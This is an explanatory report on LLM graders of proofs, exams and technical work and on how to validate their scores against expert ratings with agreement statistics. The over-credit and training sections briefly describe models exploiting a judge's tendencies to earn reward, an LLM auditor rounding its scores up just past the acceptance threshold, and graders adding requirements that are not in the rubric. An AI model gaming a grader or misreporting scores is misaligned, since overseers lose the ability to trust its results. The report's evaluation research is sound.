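# Grading technical work with language models: how their scores compare with expert ratings

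## What an LLM grader does and why its scores are checked against experts

An LLM grader is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, instructed to read a piece of work and score it. The work can be a proof, a program, a laboratory protocol, a report or a paragraph from an exam. Older automatic measures mostly counted the words an answer shared with a reference answer, and they failed when a correct answer used different words, so getting a trustworthy score for open-ended work meant paying people to read it. Language models now grade such work in seconds, and their scores are used in benchmarks, research papers, university courses and the training of other models. How far to trust such a score depends on how close it comes to the expert rating, the score that a person qualified in the field gives the same work on the same scale.

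The grader's input is one block of text, called the prompt. Dev, Paskov and colleagues describe the simplest design in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), a comparison of grading methods for the research institute RAND. Its prompt contains an instruction and a scale with a description of each possible score, which stay the same for every item, followed by the question and the answer to be graded, which change each time. The written criteria for each score are called the rubric.

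Graders of technical work often receive more than this. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, ran their graders with and without a reference solution and a marking scheme. A reference solution is a correct answer that the grader can compare with the work. A marking scheme is a rubric for one problem, with points for each step and deductions for each fault. Their scheme for the first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, for example, includes a point for an initial closed-form expression for each digit of a number.

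An LLM grader returns a score and a written reason for it. Some systems return more, such as the notebook grader built for a machine-learning course in *Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026), which gives a score, feedback tied to the rubric's criteria, a confidence level (low, medium or high) and a flag for human review. Researchers also call these systems judges, autograders or verifiers, with no firm difference between the terms.

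### One answer on a scale of 1 to 5

Suppose a student has to prove that the sum of any two odd integers is even, and writes: "An odd integer has the form 2k + 1. Adding two of them gives (2k + 1) + (2k + 1) = 4k + 2 = 2(2k + 1). This is a multiple of 2, so the sum is even." The grader receives the exercise, the student's answer and a rubric.

| Score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 5 | A complete and correct proof |
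| 4 | A complete proof with a slip that does not affect the argument |
| 3 | The right method, but the argument leaves part of the claim unproved |
| 2 | A relevant fact or example, without an argument |
| 1 | Nothing that helps to prove the claim |

To prove that the sum of two odd integers is even, a reference solution would write the integers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 and their sum as 2(a + b + 1). The student used k for both integers, so the argument covers 3 + 3 and 7 + 7 but not 3 + 7. The conclusion is true and the algebra is correct, but the claim remains unproved. An expert who applies the rubric gives the answer a 3. A good grader also returns 3 and cites the repeated letter. A generous grader returns 5 and accurately notes that the answer states the form of an odd integer, adds correctly and factors out a 2, but it doesn't mention the repeated letter, which is the proof's only flaw.

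The scores 2, 3 and 4 are partial credit, given to work that is incomplete or flawed but not worthless. A program that runs unit tests or compares final numbers can avoid partial credit, but a grader of proofs or protocols cannot, and has to judge how much each fault matters. The scale is also ordinal, meaning that its grades are ordered but the steps between them need not be equal. The step from 5 to 4 reflects a minor writing error, while the step from 4 to 3 separates a proof that establishes the claim from one that doesn't. A marking scheme would leave less of this judgment to the grader, for instance by deducting two points if one letter stands for both integers.

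### Scoring one item or choosing between two

Language models are also commonly used to compare answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes single answer grading, in which the model scores one answer, from pairwise comparison, in which it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In either method, the model can be given a reference solution. This report is about scoring one item at a time.

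A pairwise verdict shows which of two answers is better, but not whether the better one is good. It also requires a second answer, which someone marking a lab report or a safety test often does not have. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, so ten systems make 45 pairs per question and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring answers individually has drawbacks too. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to miss small differences between answers, and to shift more than pairwise verdicts when someone replaces the judge model.

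Agreement rates from pairwise comparisons and five-point scales are not directly comparable. Random guessing matches the expert half the time when the grader must choose between two answers, but only one time in five when it scores from 1 to 5. Much of the early evidence on how well models agree with experts comes from pairwise studies, so the reported percentages look higher than an equally good grader would achieve on a five-point scale.

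### Why people use graders, and why technical work is a hard case

Expert grading is slow and expensive. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on tasks from working life, specialists took over an hour on average to compare the deliverables for one task. *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (2025) cites budget as the reason for using GPT-4o instead of qualified human graders. The saving can be large. Hajizada and colleagues paid about $2.41 to grade one assignment from 23 students, which an instructor estimated would take around 10 hours by hand. The $2.41 excludes 15 to 30 minutes of rubric review and the unmeasured time staff spent checking every score before release.

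Technical work is hard to grade because the grader may need to be able to do the task to see that someone else did it wrong. A reader can tell that an essay rambles without being able to write a better one, but to notice a wrong sign in the middle of a derivation, they have to work through the line themselves.

For language models, checking an answer has not always been easier than finding one. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) reports that the models of early 2025 could not reliably tell correct olympiad solutions from wrong ones that contained an obvious fallacy. Those models were also poor at solving such problems, and their successors are far better. But being able to solve a problem does not ensure that a model will grade answers to it correctly. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 passed wrong answers to elementary mathematics problems that it solved correctly when asked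 separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. In a test of 20 judgements on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times. That fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before judging, though in many cases its own working repeated the error in the answer it was grading. It fell to 3 when the researchers had GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate call and then pasted that solution into the grading prompt as a reference.

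A reference solution still matters with current models. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six configurations of two recent models grade exam answers with the full rubric, then with only the official answer, then with neither. Removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference, but removing the official answer as well raised scores by 7.4% of full marks and made the graders agree with one another much less. The graders still separated better answers from worse ones on a mathematics question that a model can solve itself, but on questions that only the official answer could settle, the score gaps between answers shrank to about a third of their former size. Without the official answer, Lin writes, "grading turns back into answering". No human marker took part, so the experiment shows how a missing reference changes a grader's scores, but not how far any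 of the scores were from an expert's.

Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USA olympiad problems. They had two experts grade the 48 resulting proofs from 0 to 7, and had 20 models grade the same proofs. The two experts agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with the expert grades.

### From chat answers to expert tasks

Grading with language models took hold in 2023 because of results on chat. Zheng and colleagues collected around 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers by six chat models to 80 general questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 preferred the same answer as a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed 81% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with public votes on the website Chatbot Arena at a similar rate. Excluding ties removes many close calls, and with ties included, the 85% and 81% drop to 66% and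 63%. Either way, the model matched people about as well as people matched each other. But the voters were choosing which chat answer they preferred, which is different from a specialist judging whether an answer is right.

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compare pairs of answers to 25 questions from their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. It agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, and both figures were four points higher when the prompt told it to act as an expert. The dietitians agreed among themselves 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. In a written explanation, one psychologist called an answer harmful because it offered a likely diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such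 faults and tended to praise detail and close attention to the instructions. Szymanski and colleagues suspected that training was a cause, since the people whose feedback shapes chat models are mostly not specialists.

The gap has varied between studies since then. In *GDPval*, a model trained to grade agreed with professionals 66% of the time, while professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which used a five-level score, the grader matched the combined verdict of five experts exactly on two thirds of 135 items and came within one level of it on 98.5%. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that graders ranked answers to structured physics questions much as human markers did, but ranked physics essays no better than chance. Close agreement with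 experts on one kind of work is therefore weak evidence of close agreement on another.

### Over-credit and what rests on it

A grader over-credits an item when it scores it above the expert rating, as the generous grader did with the odd integers, and under-credits an item when it scores it below that rating. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes both errors. Some graders treated fragments of evidence as fully satisfying a criterion, and others added requirements that were not in the rubric. But one kind of error can be much more common than the other. In one checklist task reported in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a grader marked as present 10.4% of the elements missing from an answer and marked as missing 0.1% of those present. When nearly all the errors are in the same direction, grading more answers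 does not cancel them out.

An LLM grader can identify a student's key error and still give too many points, as happened in some cases in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of human students' mathematics. A developer who read only the grader's written reasons in these cases would wrongly conclude that it works.

A grader that overscores some answers more than others can change how a benchmark ranks systems, whereas adding half a point to every answer would leave the ranking unchanged. In an invented example, system A gets six of ten answers right and four obviously wrong, while system B gets five right and five wrong but persuasive. Experts give each right answer a 5 and each wrong one a 1, so A averages 3.4 and B 3.0. A grader that differs from the experts only in giving the persuasive wrong answers a 3 leaves A at 3.4 but raises B to 4.0, which puts the worse system ahead. *When Answer Evaluation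 Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges without a reference answer tend to over-credit wrong answers, and that the choice of judge changes how question-answering systems rank.

Even a small overestimate matters when a score decides whether work passes. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), an LLM auditor scored 23 packages of research material, and for 17 of them it rounded its overall mean up just enough to clear the threshold for acceptance. In safety testing, the effect of an error depends on what the test measures. *LLM judges on trial*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists help with cyberattacks among the capabilities that evaluations look for. In a test of that capability, a grader that scores too high makes a model look more dangerous than it is, and one that scores too low hides a real danger.

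Grading errors matter even more in training, because the model changes in response to its scores. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes Math-Shepherd, which automatically checks each step of a mathematical solution and uses the result as a reward for the model that wrote it. This brought a small model to 84.1% on a set of school mathematics problems, so training on automatic scores can improve a model. But training also reinforces any wrong answers that the grader scores highly. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, lists this among the known faults of LLM judges: a model trained to raise its scores can learn a judge's tendencies and be rewarded for exploiting them. If a grader gives full marks to confident proofs that contain a gap, enough rounds of training will produce a model that writes such proofs. Few studies have directly measured how much harm a given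 amount of over-crediting does in training.

Comparing LLM graders only with one another does not reveal errors they share. Asking people whether a grader's reasons sound sensible is not much more reliable. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4's verdicts to voters who had chosen differently, the voters found them reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes, and some may have been due to a fluent explanation. Because the two are hard to tell apart afterwards, experts need to score the work before they see the grader's score.

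## Collecting expert scores to compare with

Hiding the grader's score from the experts removes one source of error, but their scores can still mislead if they see mostly good work, read the rubric differently or rely on the same wrong reference solution. A sound procedure is to sample work from the whole scale, write anchors for each grade, and train the experts on shared examples. Two experts then score at least part of the sample independently, and their disagreements are settled with the original scores kept on record.

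### From the sample to the settled score

If almost all the work deserves the same grade, even a useless grader can look accurate. SummEval, a collection of summaries that people rated from 1 to 5, has this problem. According to figures in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), 89% of the human consistency ratings and 88% of the fluency ratings are 5s. A program that always printed 5 would therefore match 89% of the consistency ratings.

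Choosing a sample that covers the whole grading scale is hard because nobody knows the grades in advance. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected verdicts of correct or incorrect on more than 5,000 model-written proofs. They monitored the results and added harder competitions when the models were doing too well, and 43% of the final proofs are correct. Ospanov and colleagues instead drew a target grade at random for each proof and planted errors to match it. If neither method is practical, one expert can roughly sort a larger pool of work into good, middling and bad, and researchers can then sample equal numbers from each group.

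A balanced sample shows how well a grader does at each grade, but the overall agreement rate on that sample isn't the rate to expect in use. Suppose a grader matches the experts on 90% of top-grade work and 50% of the rest. It will match them on 70% of a sample that is half top-grade, but on about 85% of work that is 88% top-grade. Reporting the rate for each grade lets readers calculate the overall rate for their own mix of work.

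The items should also be a random sample, not the first ones in the pile. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, compared LLM graders with pairs of human markers on a computer-vision exam worth 35 points. Over all 570 students, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was 1.64 points away from the markers' average, and the two markers were 2.61 points apart. On the first 100 students, the model was only 1.23 points away and the markers were 3.43 apart. The model's error was therefore just over a third of the gap between the markers for the first 100 students, but nearly two thirds for all 570.

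Anchors are descriptions or examples that define what each grade means. Without them, experts could grade the student's proof about odd integers differently. One might give it a 3 for using the right method but leaving a gap, while another might give it a 2 because the argument covers only two equal numbers, which makes it little more than an example. Including a scored example of this kind in the rubric settles which grade applies before marking starts.

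Without shared anchors, experts can end up marking different things. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), three annotators each wrote their own checklist for the same business-school questions and used it to score the same model-written answers. The checklists had 10.7 criteria on average, and two checklists for one question differed in length by 3.6 criteria. One answer received scores ranging from 0% to 100%. Sharing criteria does not always help. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026), two instructors scored 930 written answers with the same five criteria. They agreed moderately on four of them, but their intraclass correlation on "Quality" was −0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean none.

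A language model can draft the anchors if experts check them. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for ProofBench, a set of competition proofs graded by experts. The experts judged about 85% of the marking schemes reasonable. The other 15% or so could have misled a grader who followed them strictly. Ma and colleagues told the experts to use the schemes as a reference and to give full credit for valid proofs that used a different approach.

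Next, the experts practise scoring. The instructors in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), a study of physics exams, went through the rubric and scored sample responses together before each round. These responses were not part of the dataset, which matters because experts who have discussed an answer will naturally agree about it afterwards. Dekoninck and colleagues ran a larger pilot with four experienced judges and about 300 proofs, then rewrote the instructions to specify how many omissions a correct proof may contain. Without this step, the scores still reflect how harshly each expert marks. Of the paired markers on the computer-vision exam, the two who differed most were 3.1 points apart on average for the same students.

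Two experts then score the same items without seeing each other's scores. If only one expert scores each item, any error that expert overlooks becomes part of the reference, and nobody can tell how often this happens. The items for double scoring should be a random part of the sample, since choosing only the doubtful ones would make the experts look less consistent than they are. Rotating the partners also helps. On the computer-vision exam, each fixed pair marked its own batch of students, so a low average could mean severe markers or weak students.

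Some of the resulting disagreements are too large to settle by averaging. Two markers on that exam gave the same paper totals that differed by 24.1 points. Dekoninck and colleagues had a coordinator review disagreements, and most arose because one judge had overlooked an error in the proof, not because the instructions were unclear. If one expert gives a proof 7 out of 7 and another finds a broken lemma and gives it 3, the average is 5, which neither expert would consider right. Ma and colleagues settled such cases by discussion, and a third expert can decide when discussion fails.

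The original scores should be kept after the experts settle their disagreements, because only those scores show how far apart the experts were. They also reveal clerical errors. On a second exam that Habibullah and colleagues studied, nine of 1,038 records show a zero from one marker and nonzero marks from the other, which a file of averages would have hidden.

### Agreement between experts as the yardstick

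A grader cannot agree perfectly with experts who disagree with each other, so its agreement rate is hard to interpret without theirs. Two rates are common on short scales: exact agreement, the share of items given the same score, and within-one agreement, the share given scores at most one point apart. In ProofBench, where grades run from 0 to 7, the experts' within-one agreement was 87.5%. In Trojan-Bench(H), a set of 48 proofs in which Ospanov and colleagues planted errors, two experts agreed exactly on 58% and within one point on 85%. A grader that matched one expert's exact grade on 55% of these proofs would agree with that expert nearly as often as the other expert did, even though 55% looks low by itself.

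The expert scores have to come from the same kind of work that the grader scores. When Ospanov and colleagues had two experts check 50 further proofs, in which a language model had inserted the errors, the experts never differed by more than one point, although they agreed exactly on only 51%. A grader with 85% within-one agreement would match the experts on the first set but fall well short of them on the second.

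| Source | Work and scale | Items with two or more scores | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Competition proofs, 0 to 7 | About 180 | 87.5% within one point |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Proofs with errors planted by hand, 0 to 7 | 48 | 58% exact, 85% within one point |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Proofs with errors planted by a model, 0 to 7 | 50 | 51% exact, 100% within one point |
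| Dekoninck and colleagues | Competition proofs, correct or incorrect | About 500 | 90.4% same verdict |
| Habibullah and colleagues | Computer-vision exam, 35 points | 570 | 2.61 points apart on average |
| Patel and colleagues | Business-case answers, 0 to 100% | 10 | 46.7% of pairs within 10 percentage points |

Agreement between experts also gives an estimate of how often each of them is wrong. If two judges independently err with probability p, the probability that both are right or both are wrong, and so agree, is (1 − p)² + p². Dekoninck and colleagues observed 90.4% agreement, which gives p of about 5%. Even a perfect grader would therefore agree with a single judge only about 95% of the time. The true error rate is probably somewhat higher, because judges do not err independently. Both can miss a well-hidden gap and so agree on the wrong verdict.

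For the same reason, a grader that agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other is as consistent as an expert, but not necessarily as correct. Where experts barely agree, as with the "Quality" criterion, the comparison cannot show whether a grader is good, and the rubric needs to be improved.

### Why the average of two experts flatters a grader

When two experts score each item, the obvious reference is the average of their scores. Averaging cancels part of the random error in each expert's score, so the average is a less noisy reference for the grader than one expert's score is for the other.

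Results from Habibullah and colleagues show the size of this effect. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on marks from the computer-vision exam and the second exam, then tested it on 114 computer-vision students whose work it had not seen. Its scores were 1.84 points from the average of the two markers, but 2.35 points from either marker alone. The two markers were 2.83 points apart on the same students. The model was therefore about half a point closer to each marker than they were to each other, but comparing it with their average makes this advantage look like about a full point.

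A little algebra shows where the difference comes from. Suppose every score is the work's true merit plus an independent random error, with variance σ² for each expert and τ² for the grader. The variance of the gap between two scores is then the sum of the variances of their errors:

| Comparison | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|
| One expert and the other | 2σ² |
| Grader and one expert | τ² + σ² |
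| Grader and the average of two experts | τ² + σ²/2 |

A grader as noisy as an expert has τ² = σ². Its gap to a single expert has variance 2σ², the same as the gap between the experts. Its gap to their average has variance 1.5σ², which makes the typical gap 13% smaller, so a grader that is only as good as an expert appears better. A grader could have 50% more error variance than an expert and still appear equal. The model is crude, but it fits the exam well. From the gaps of 2.83 and 2.35, it predicts a gap to the average of about 1.88, and the observed gap is 1.84.

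Whether a model appears to match experts can depend on whether its scores are compared with the experts' average or with each expert's scores separately. Over all 570 students, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without any special training, was 2.43 points from the markers' average, which seems better than the 2.61 points between the markers. But it was 3.10 and 2.51 points from the individual markers, or about 2.8 on average, which is slightly worse than the gap between the markers, though within the margin of sampling error. Kim and colleagues found that ChatGPT agreed with the average of two instructors more closely than the instructors agreed with each other on all five criteria, but they warn that averaging may account for part of that lead. On the total score, ChatGPT agreed with the instructors less closely than they agreed with each other, whichever reference was used. Its intraclass correlation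 was 0.763 with their average, and 0.700 and 0.767 with the individual instructors, compared with 0.819 between the two instructors.

A fair test treats the grader as a third marker alongside two experts. For each item, the test averages the gaps between the grader's score and each expert's score, then subtracts the gap between the two experts' scores. If the mean over all items is below zero, the grader is closer to the experts than they are to each other. Habibullah and colleagues used this test for their main conclusions. It works only if someone has kept both experts' original scores.

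Averages cause a further problem on a short ordinal scale. If two experts give a 3 and a 4, the average is 3.5, and a grader that returns whole numbers can never match it exactly. Averaging also treats the steps of the scale as equal in size. The average can still be a good estimate of what an item deserves, provided that the grader's agreement with it is compared with a third expert's agreement with the same average.

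### Faults in the expert scores themselves

Sometimes the reference solution is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics and compared their final answers with solutions from the experts who contributed the problems. The researchers initially marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and each corrected solution confirmed Astra's answer. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. Two problems also left a convention open, which made more than one number a fair answer, so the researchers widened the answer key.

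These comparisons were numerical and involved no LLM grader. A faulty reference solution is harder to spot when there is one, because if an expert and the grader both use it, both mark the correct answer down and their shared mistake counts as agreement. Rechecking every item on which a strong model contradicts the reference will catch many such errors. But this alone can only raise the model's score, because it misses items where a wrong answer matched a wrong solution. A random sample of the answers marked correct therefore needs rechecking too.

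False agreement also arises when experts see the model's score before giving their own. The clearest measurement comes from crowdworkers rather than experts. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 crowdworkers to label quotations from community discussions by theme, some with a language model's suggestions and some without. Majority votes matched 40% of GPT-4's labels among workers who saw no suggestions and 81% to 87% among those who did, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. Measured against the workers' labels, GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false labels, was 0.47 without suggestions and 0.79 with them, although GPT-4's labels were the same.

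The suggestions also made the workers agree more with each other. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% with the suggestions already highlighted. Showing experts the grader's output could therefore inflate both their agreement with each other and their agreement with the grader. Experts might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do, and a proof leaves less room for interpretation than a conversation about vaccines, but Schroeder and colleagues tested neither experts nor proofs.

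Patel and colleagues recorded their annotators' judgments before and after showing them the model's score. In the blind comparison, the model's score was within 10 percentage points of the human score only 40% of the time, and was 6.4 points higher on average. After seeing the model's score and reasoning, the annotators called the score acceptable or mainly acceptable in 96% of cases. These figures are rough because they come from only ten answers, but the contrast is large.

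Some help from a model may not bias expert scores. Once their judges had graded several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing them a model-written list of possible problems in each proof, without a verdict. The judges reported that the lists made them faster and more accurate. The model that wrote the lists, o4-mini, agreed with the judges about as often after the change as before, so there was no sign that the lists had biased the judges towards its verdicts. The researchers could check this only because they had first collected verdicts without the lists.

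In other datasets, a model supplies the reference scores. Ospanov and colleagues had a language model write flawed proofs to fit a chosen grade and used that grade as the correct answer. In their audit of 50 such proofs, the intended grade matched the experts' exactly in 67% of cases and was within one point in 83%. About one label in six was therefore off by two points or more, although the two experts never differed by that much on these proofs. Such labels can be useful for training, but agreement with them doesn't show agreement with experts, and a description of the dataset should state who or what produced each score.

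### How many items are enough

An agreement rate from a sample is an estimate with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of items. For a rate of 85% on 50 items, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/50), or about 5 percentage points. The true rate will usually lie within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Items | Standard error at 60% agreement | Likely range | Standard error at 85% agreement | Likely range |
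|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 points | 46–74% | 5.0 points | 75–95% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 53–67% | 2.5 points | 80–90% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 57–63% | 1.1 points | 83–87% |

Fifty expert-scored items are enough to show that a grader does not work. Two hundred can be enough to distinguish 85% agreement from 75%, but detecting differences of two or three percentage points takes a thousand or more, because halving the sampling error requires four times as many items.

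Small samples also make estimates of expert agreement imprecise. The 85% within-one agreement in Trojan-Bench(H) is based on 48 proofs and has a likely range of 75% to 95%, which is too wide to tell whether those experts were more or less consistent than ProofBench's, at 87.5%. The precision depends on how many items have two scores, not on their share of the dataset. Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges score about 500 proofs, only about 10% of their dataset, while Ma and colleagues had more than one expert score about 180, or 41% of theirs.

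Comparing two graders takes fewer items if both score the same ones. Suppose both score the same 200 items, and the first alone matches the expert on 20 and the second alone on 10. The first grader's agreement rate is then 5 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 2.7 points. If each grader had scored a separate sample of 200, with agreement rates of 85% and 80%, the standard error would be 3.8 points. Results for individual grades need more items. If 200 items are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 7, each grade has only 25, and an agreement rate of 85% has a standard error of 7 points.

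All of these figures assume that the items are independent. Several answers to the same problem are not, because a grader that misunderstands the problem may misjudge all of them. Trojan-Bench(H), for example, has 48 proofs, eight for each of six problems. If the correlation between results on the same problem were 0.2, those 48 proofs would give about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the standard error of an 85% rate would grow from 5 points to 8. When expert time is limited, scoring an answer to a new problem usually adds more information than scoring another answer to an old one.

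## Measuring agreement on an ordinal scale

The basic measures of agreement between experts and a grader all come from a confusion matrix. This table counts how often each combination of expert score and grader score occurs when both score the same items. The matrix below is an invented example in which an expert and an LLM grader each scored the same 100 outputs from 1 to 5.

| Expert score | Grader: 1 | Grader: 2 | Grader: 3 | Grader: 4 | Grader: 5 | Total |
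|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 25 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 15 | 1 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 14 | 3 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 7 | 13 | 28 | 37 | 15 | 100 |

The grader and the expert gave the same score to the 51 outputs on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The grader scored the 39 outputs to the right of the diagonal too high and the 10 to the left too low. Its most common error was giving a 4 to an output the expert gave a 3, which happened 15 times.

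Let d be the grader's score minus the expert's score for one item, and n the number of items. The table below defines the usual measures. Its last column shows the results for a program that gives every item a 3, the expert's most common score.

| Measure | Formula | Grader | Always 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Share of items with d = 0 | 51% | 30% |
| Within-one agreement | Share of items with d = −1, 0 or 1 | 94% | 75% |
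| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Sum of the sizes of d, ignoring signs, divided by n | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Bias | Sum of d, with signs, divided by n | +0.35 | −0.05 |
| Pearson correlation | Covariance of the two sets of scores, divided by the product of their standard deviations | 0.80 | undefined |
| Spearman rank correlation | Pearson correlation of the ranks | 0.79 | undefined |
| Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) | 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap expected by chance) | 0.76 | 0 |

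### What a constant guess scores

Exact agreement counts a miss by one point the same as a miss by four. Within-one agreement separates them, but it favors middle scores, because a 3 is within one point of a 2, a 3 and a 4. The program that always answers 3 reaches 75% on this measure, so the grader's 94% is less impressive than it looks. MAE measures the size of the misses but not their direction. Bias shows whether scores are too high or too low on average, but errors in opposite directions cancel out, which is why the program that always answers 3 has a bias of only −0.05, compared with the grader's +0.35.

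Language models can give middle scores far more often than human raters do. In *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-120B score 1,500 school essays from 0 to 4 with six prompts. With one prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, the model gave a 2 to about 59% of the essays, while human raters gave a 2 to 20%. The model's scores were still within one point of the human scores for about 78% of the essays, although they matched exactly for only 38% to 45%, depending on the school year.

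Within-one agreement can also hide an improvement. On the sixth-grade essays, exact agreement rose from 43% with a plain prompt that had examples to 60% with a more carefully structured prompt that had annotated examples. Within-one agreement rose only from 91% to 93%, because it was already close to its maximum.

Some graders are less accurate than a constant guess. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade olympiad proofs from MathArena, a project that publishes model-written solutions with human grades from 0 to 7. With a single prompt and no reference solution, the model came within one point of the human grade 32% of the time. Always giving the most common grade would have done so 56% of the time, even though the researchers had discarded most of the proofs graded 0 to balance the set. The model's MAE was 2.32 points, compared with 1.87 for always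 giving the average grade. Yet its Pearson correlation with the human grades was 0.67, which by itself would suggest a fairly good grader. The model could partly tell better proofs from worse ones, but it scored weak proofs far too high.

The constant-guess baseline has to be calculated from the same data as the grader's result. Mahdavi and colleagues also tested the grader on 90 solutions to problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human graders had scored these from 1 to 4, and the researchers converted the scores to 1, 3, 5 and 7. The grader's within-one agreement was 50%, compared with 31% for the constant guess. The baseline is lower partly because the converted grades are two points apart, so a constant guess gets no credit for neighbouring grades. For the same reason, the rise from 32% to 50% does not show how much better the model graded the second set.

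### Why correlation misses a constant shift

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's coefficient uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses their ranks. Tied items share the average of their ranks, so all 30 outputs with an expert score of 3 have rank 50.5. Spearman's coefficient suits an ordinal scale because it does not require equal steps between scores, but on a short scale most items are tied, so the ranks distinguish few of them.

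Neither correlation coefficient changes if the grader's scores all shift by the same amount. Suppose the grader in the example gave every output one point more, on a scale extended to 6. The correlations would stay at 0.80 and 0.79, but exact agreement would fall from 51% to 10% and bias would rise to +1.35.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German law exam cases, had six models grade solutions that 12 AI systems had written to 15 cases. The main judge was GPT-5.4-mini, and each of the other five ranked the systems in nearly the same order, with Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. But at the pass mark of 50 points out of 100, GPT-5.4-mini passed 62% of the solutions and Qwen3.5-397B passed 88%. When the researchers corrected Qwen's scores for the average amount by which they exceeded human reviewers' scores, its pass rate fell to 58%. Either judge would do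 for ranking the systems, but the share of solutions that pass depends heavily on which judge is used.

Those high correlations use each system's average score over 15 cases, and averaging cancels much of the error in single scores. For individual solutions written by AI systems, GPT-5.4-mini's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.64 with the average of three human reviewers' scores. A high correlation between system averages is therefore weak evidence that the score for a single piece of work is reliable.

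### Quadratic weighted kappa

QWK penalises large gaps more than small ones and corrects for chance. Its general formula is

QWK = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of items with expert score i and grader score j, and K is the number of grades. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated, which is the total of row i times the total of column j, divided by n. In the example, the expected number of outputs with expert score 2 and grader score 4 is 25 × 37 / 100 = 9.25, and the actual number is 4.

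The divisor (K − 1)² cancels out, so the calculation needs only the squared gaps. The example has 43 gaps of one point and six gaps of two points, so the squared gaps add up to 43 × 1 + 6 × 4 = 67, or 0.67 per output. Shuffling the grader's scores at random among the outputs would give an average squared gap of 2.79. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.67/2.79 = 0.76.

An equivalent formula makes it easier to see what affects the result:

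QWK = 2 × covariance / (expert variance + grader variance + bias²)

The covariance in the example is 1.06, and the two variances are 1.45 and 1.22. The formula includes bias, so QWK, unlike correlation, falls when every score shifts. Giving every output the extra point would lower QWK from 0.76 to 0.47. But because bias is squared, a moderate bias has little effect. Removing only the grader's bias of +0.35 would raise QWK from 0.76 to just 0.79.

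Ospanov and colleagues cite a convention from educational testing that treats a QWK of 0.70 or more as acceptable for automated scoring, and they caution that requirements differ between fields. The invented grader exceeds that threshold even though its scores are generous. Its QWK of 0.76 is also the same as that between the two experts who graded the 48 hand-altered proofs in Ospanov and colleagues' study, but those experts' average scores differed by only 0.08 points, on a longer scale.

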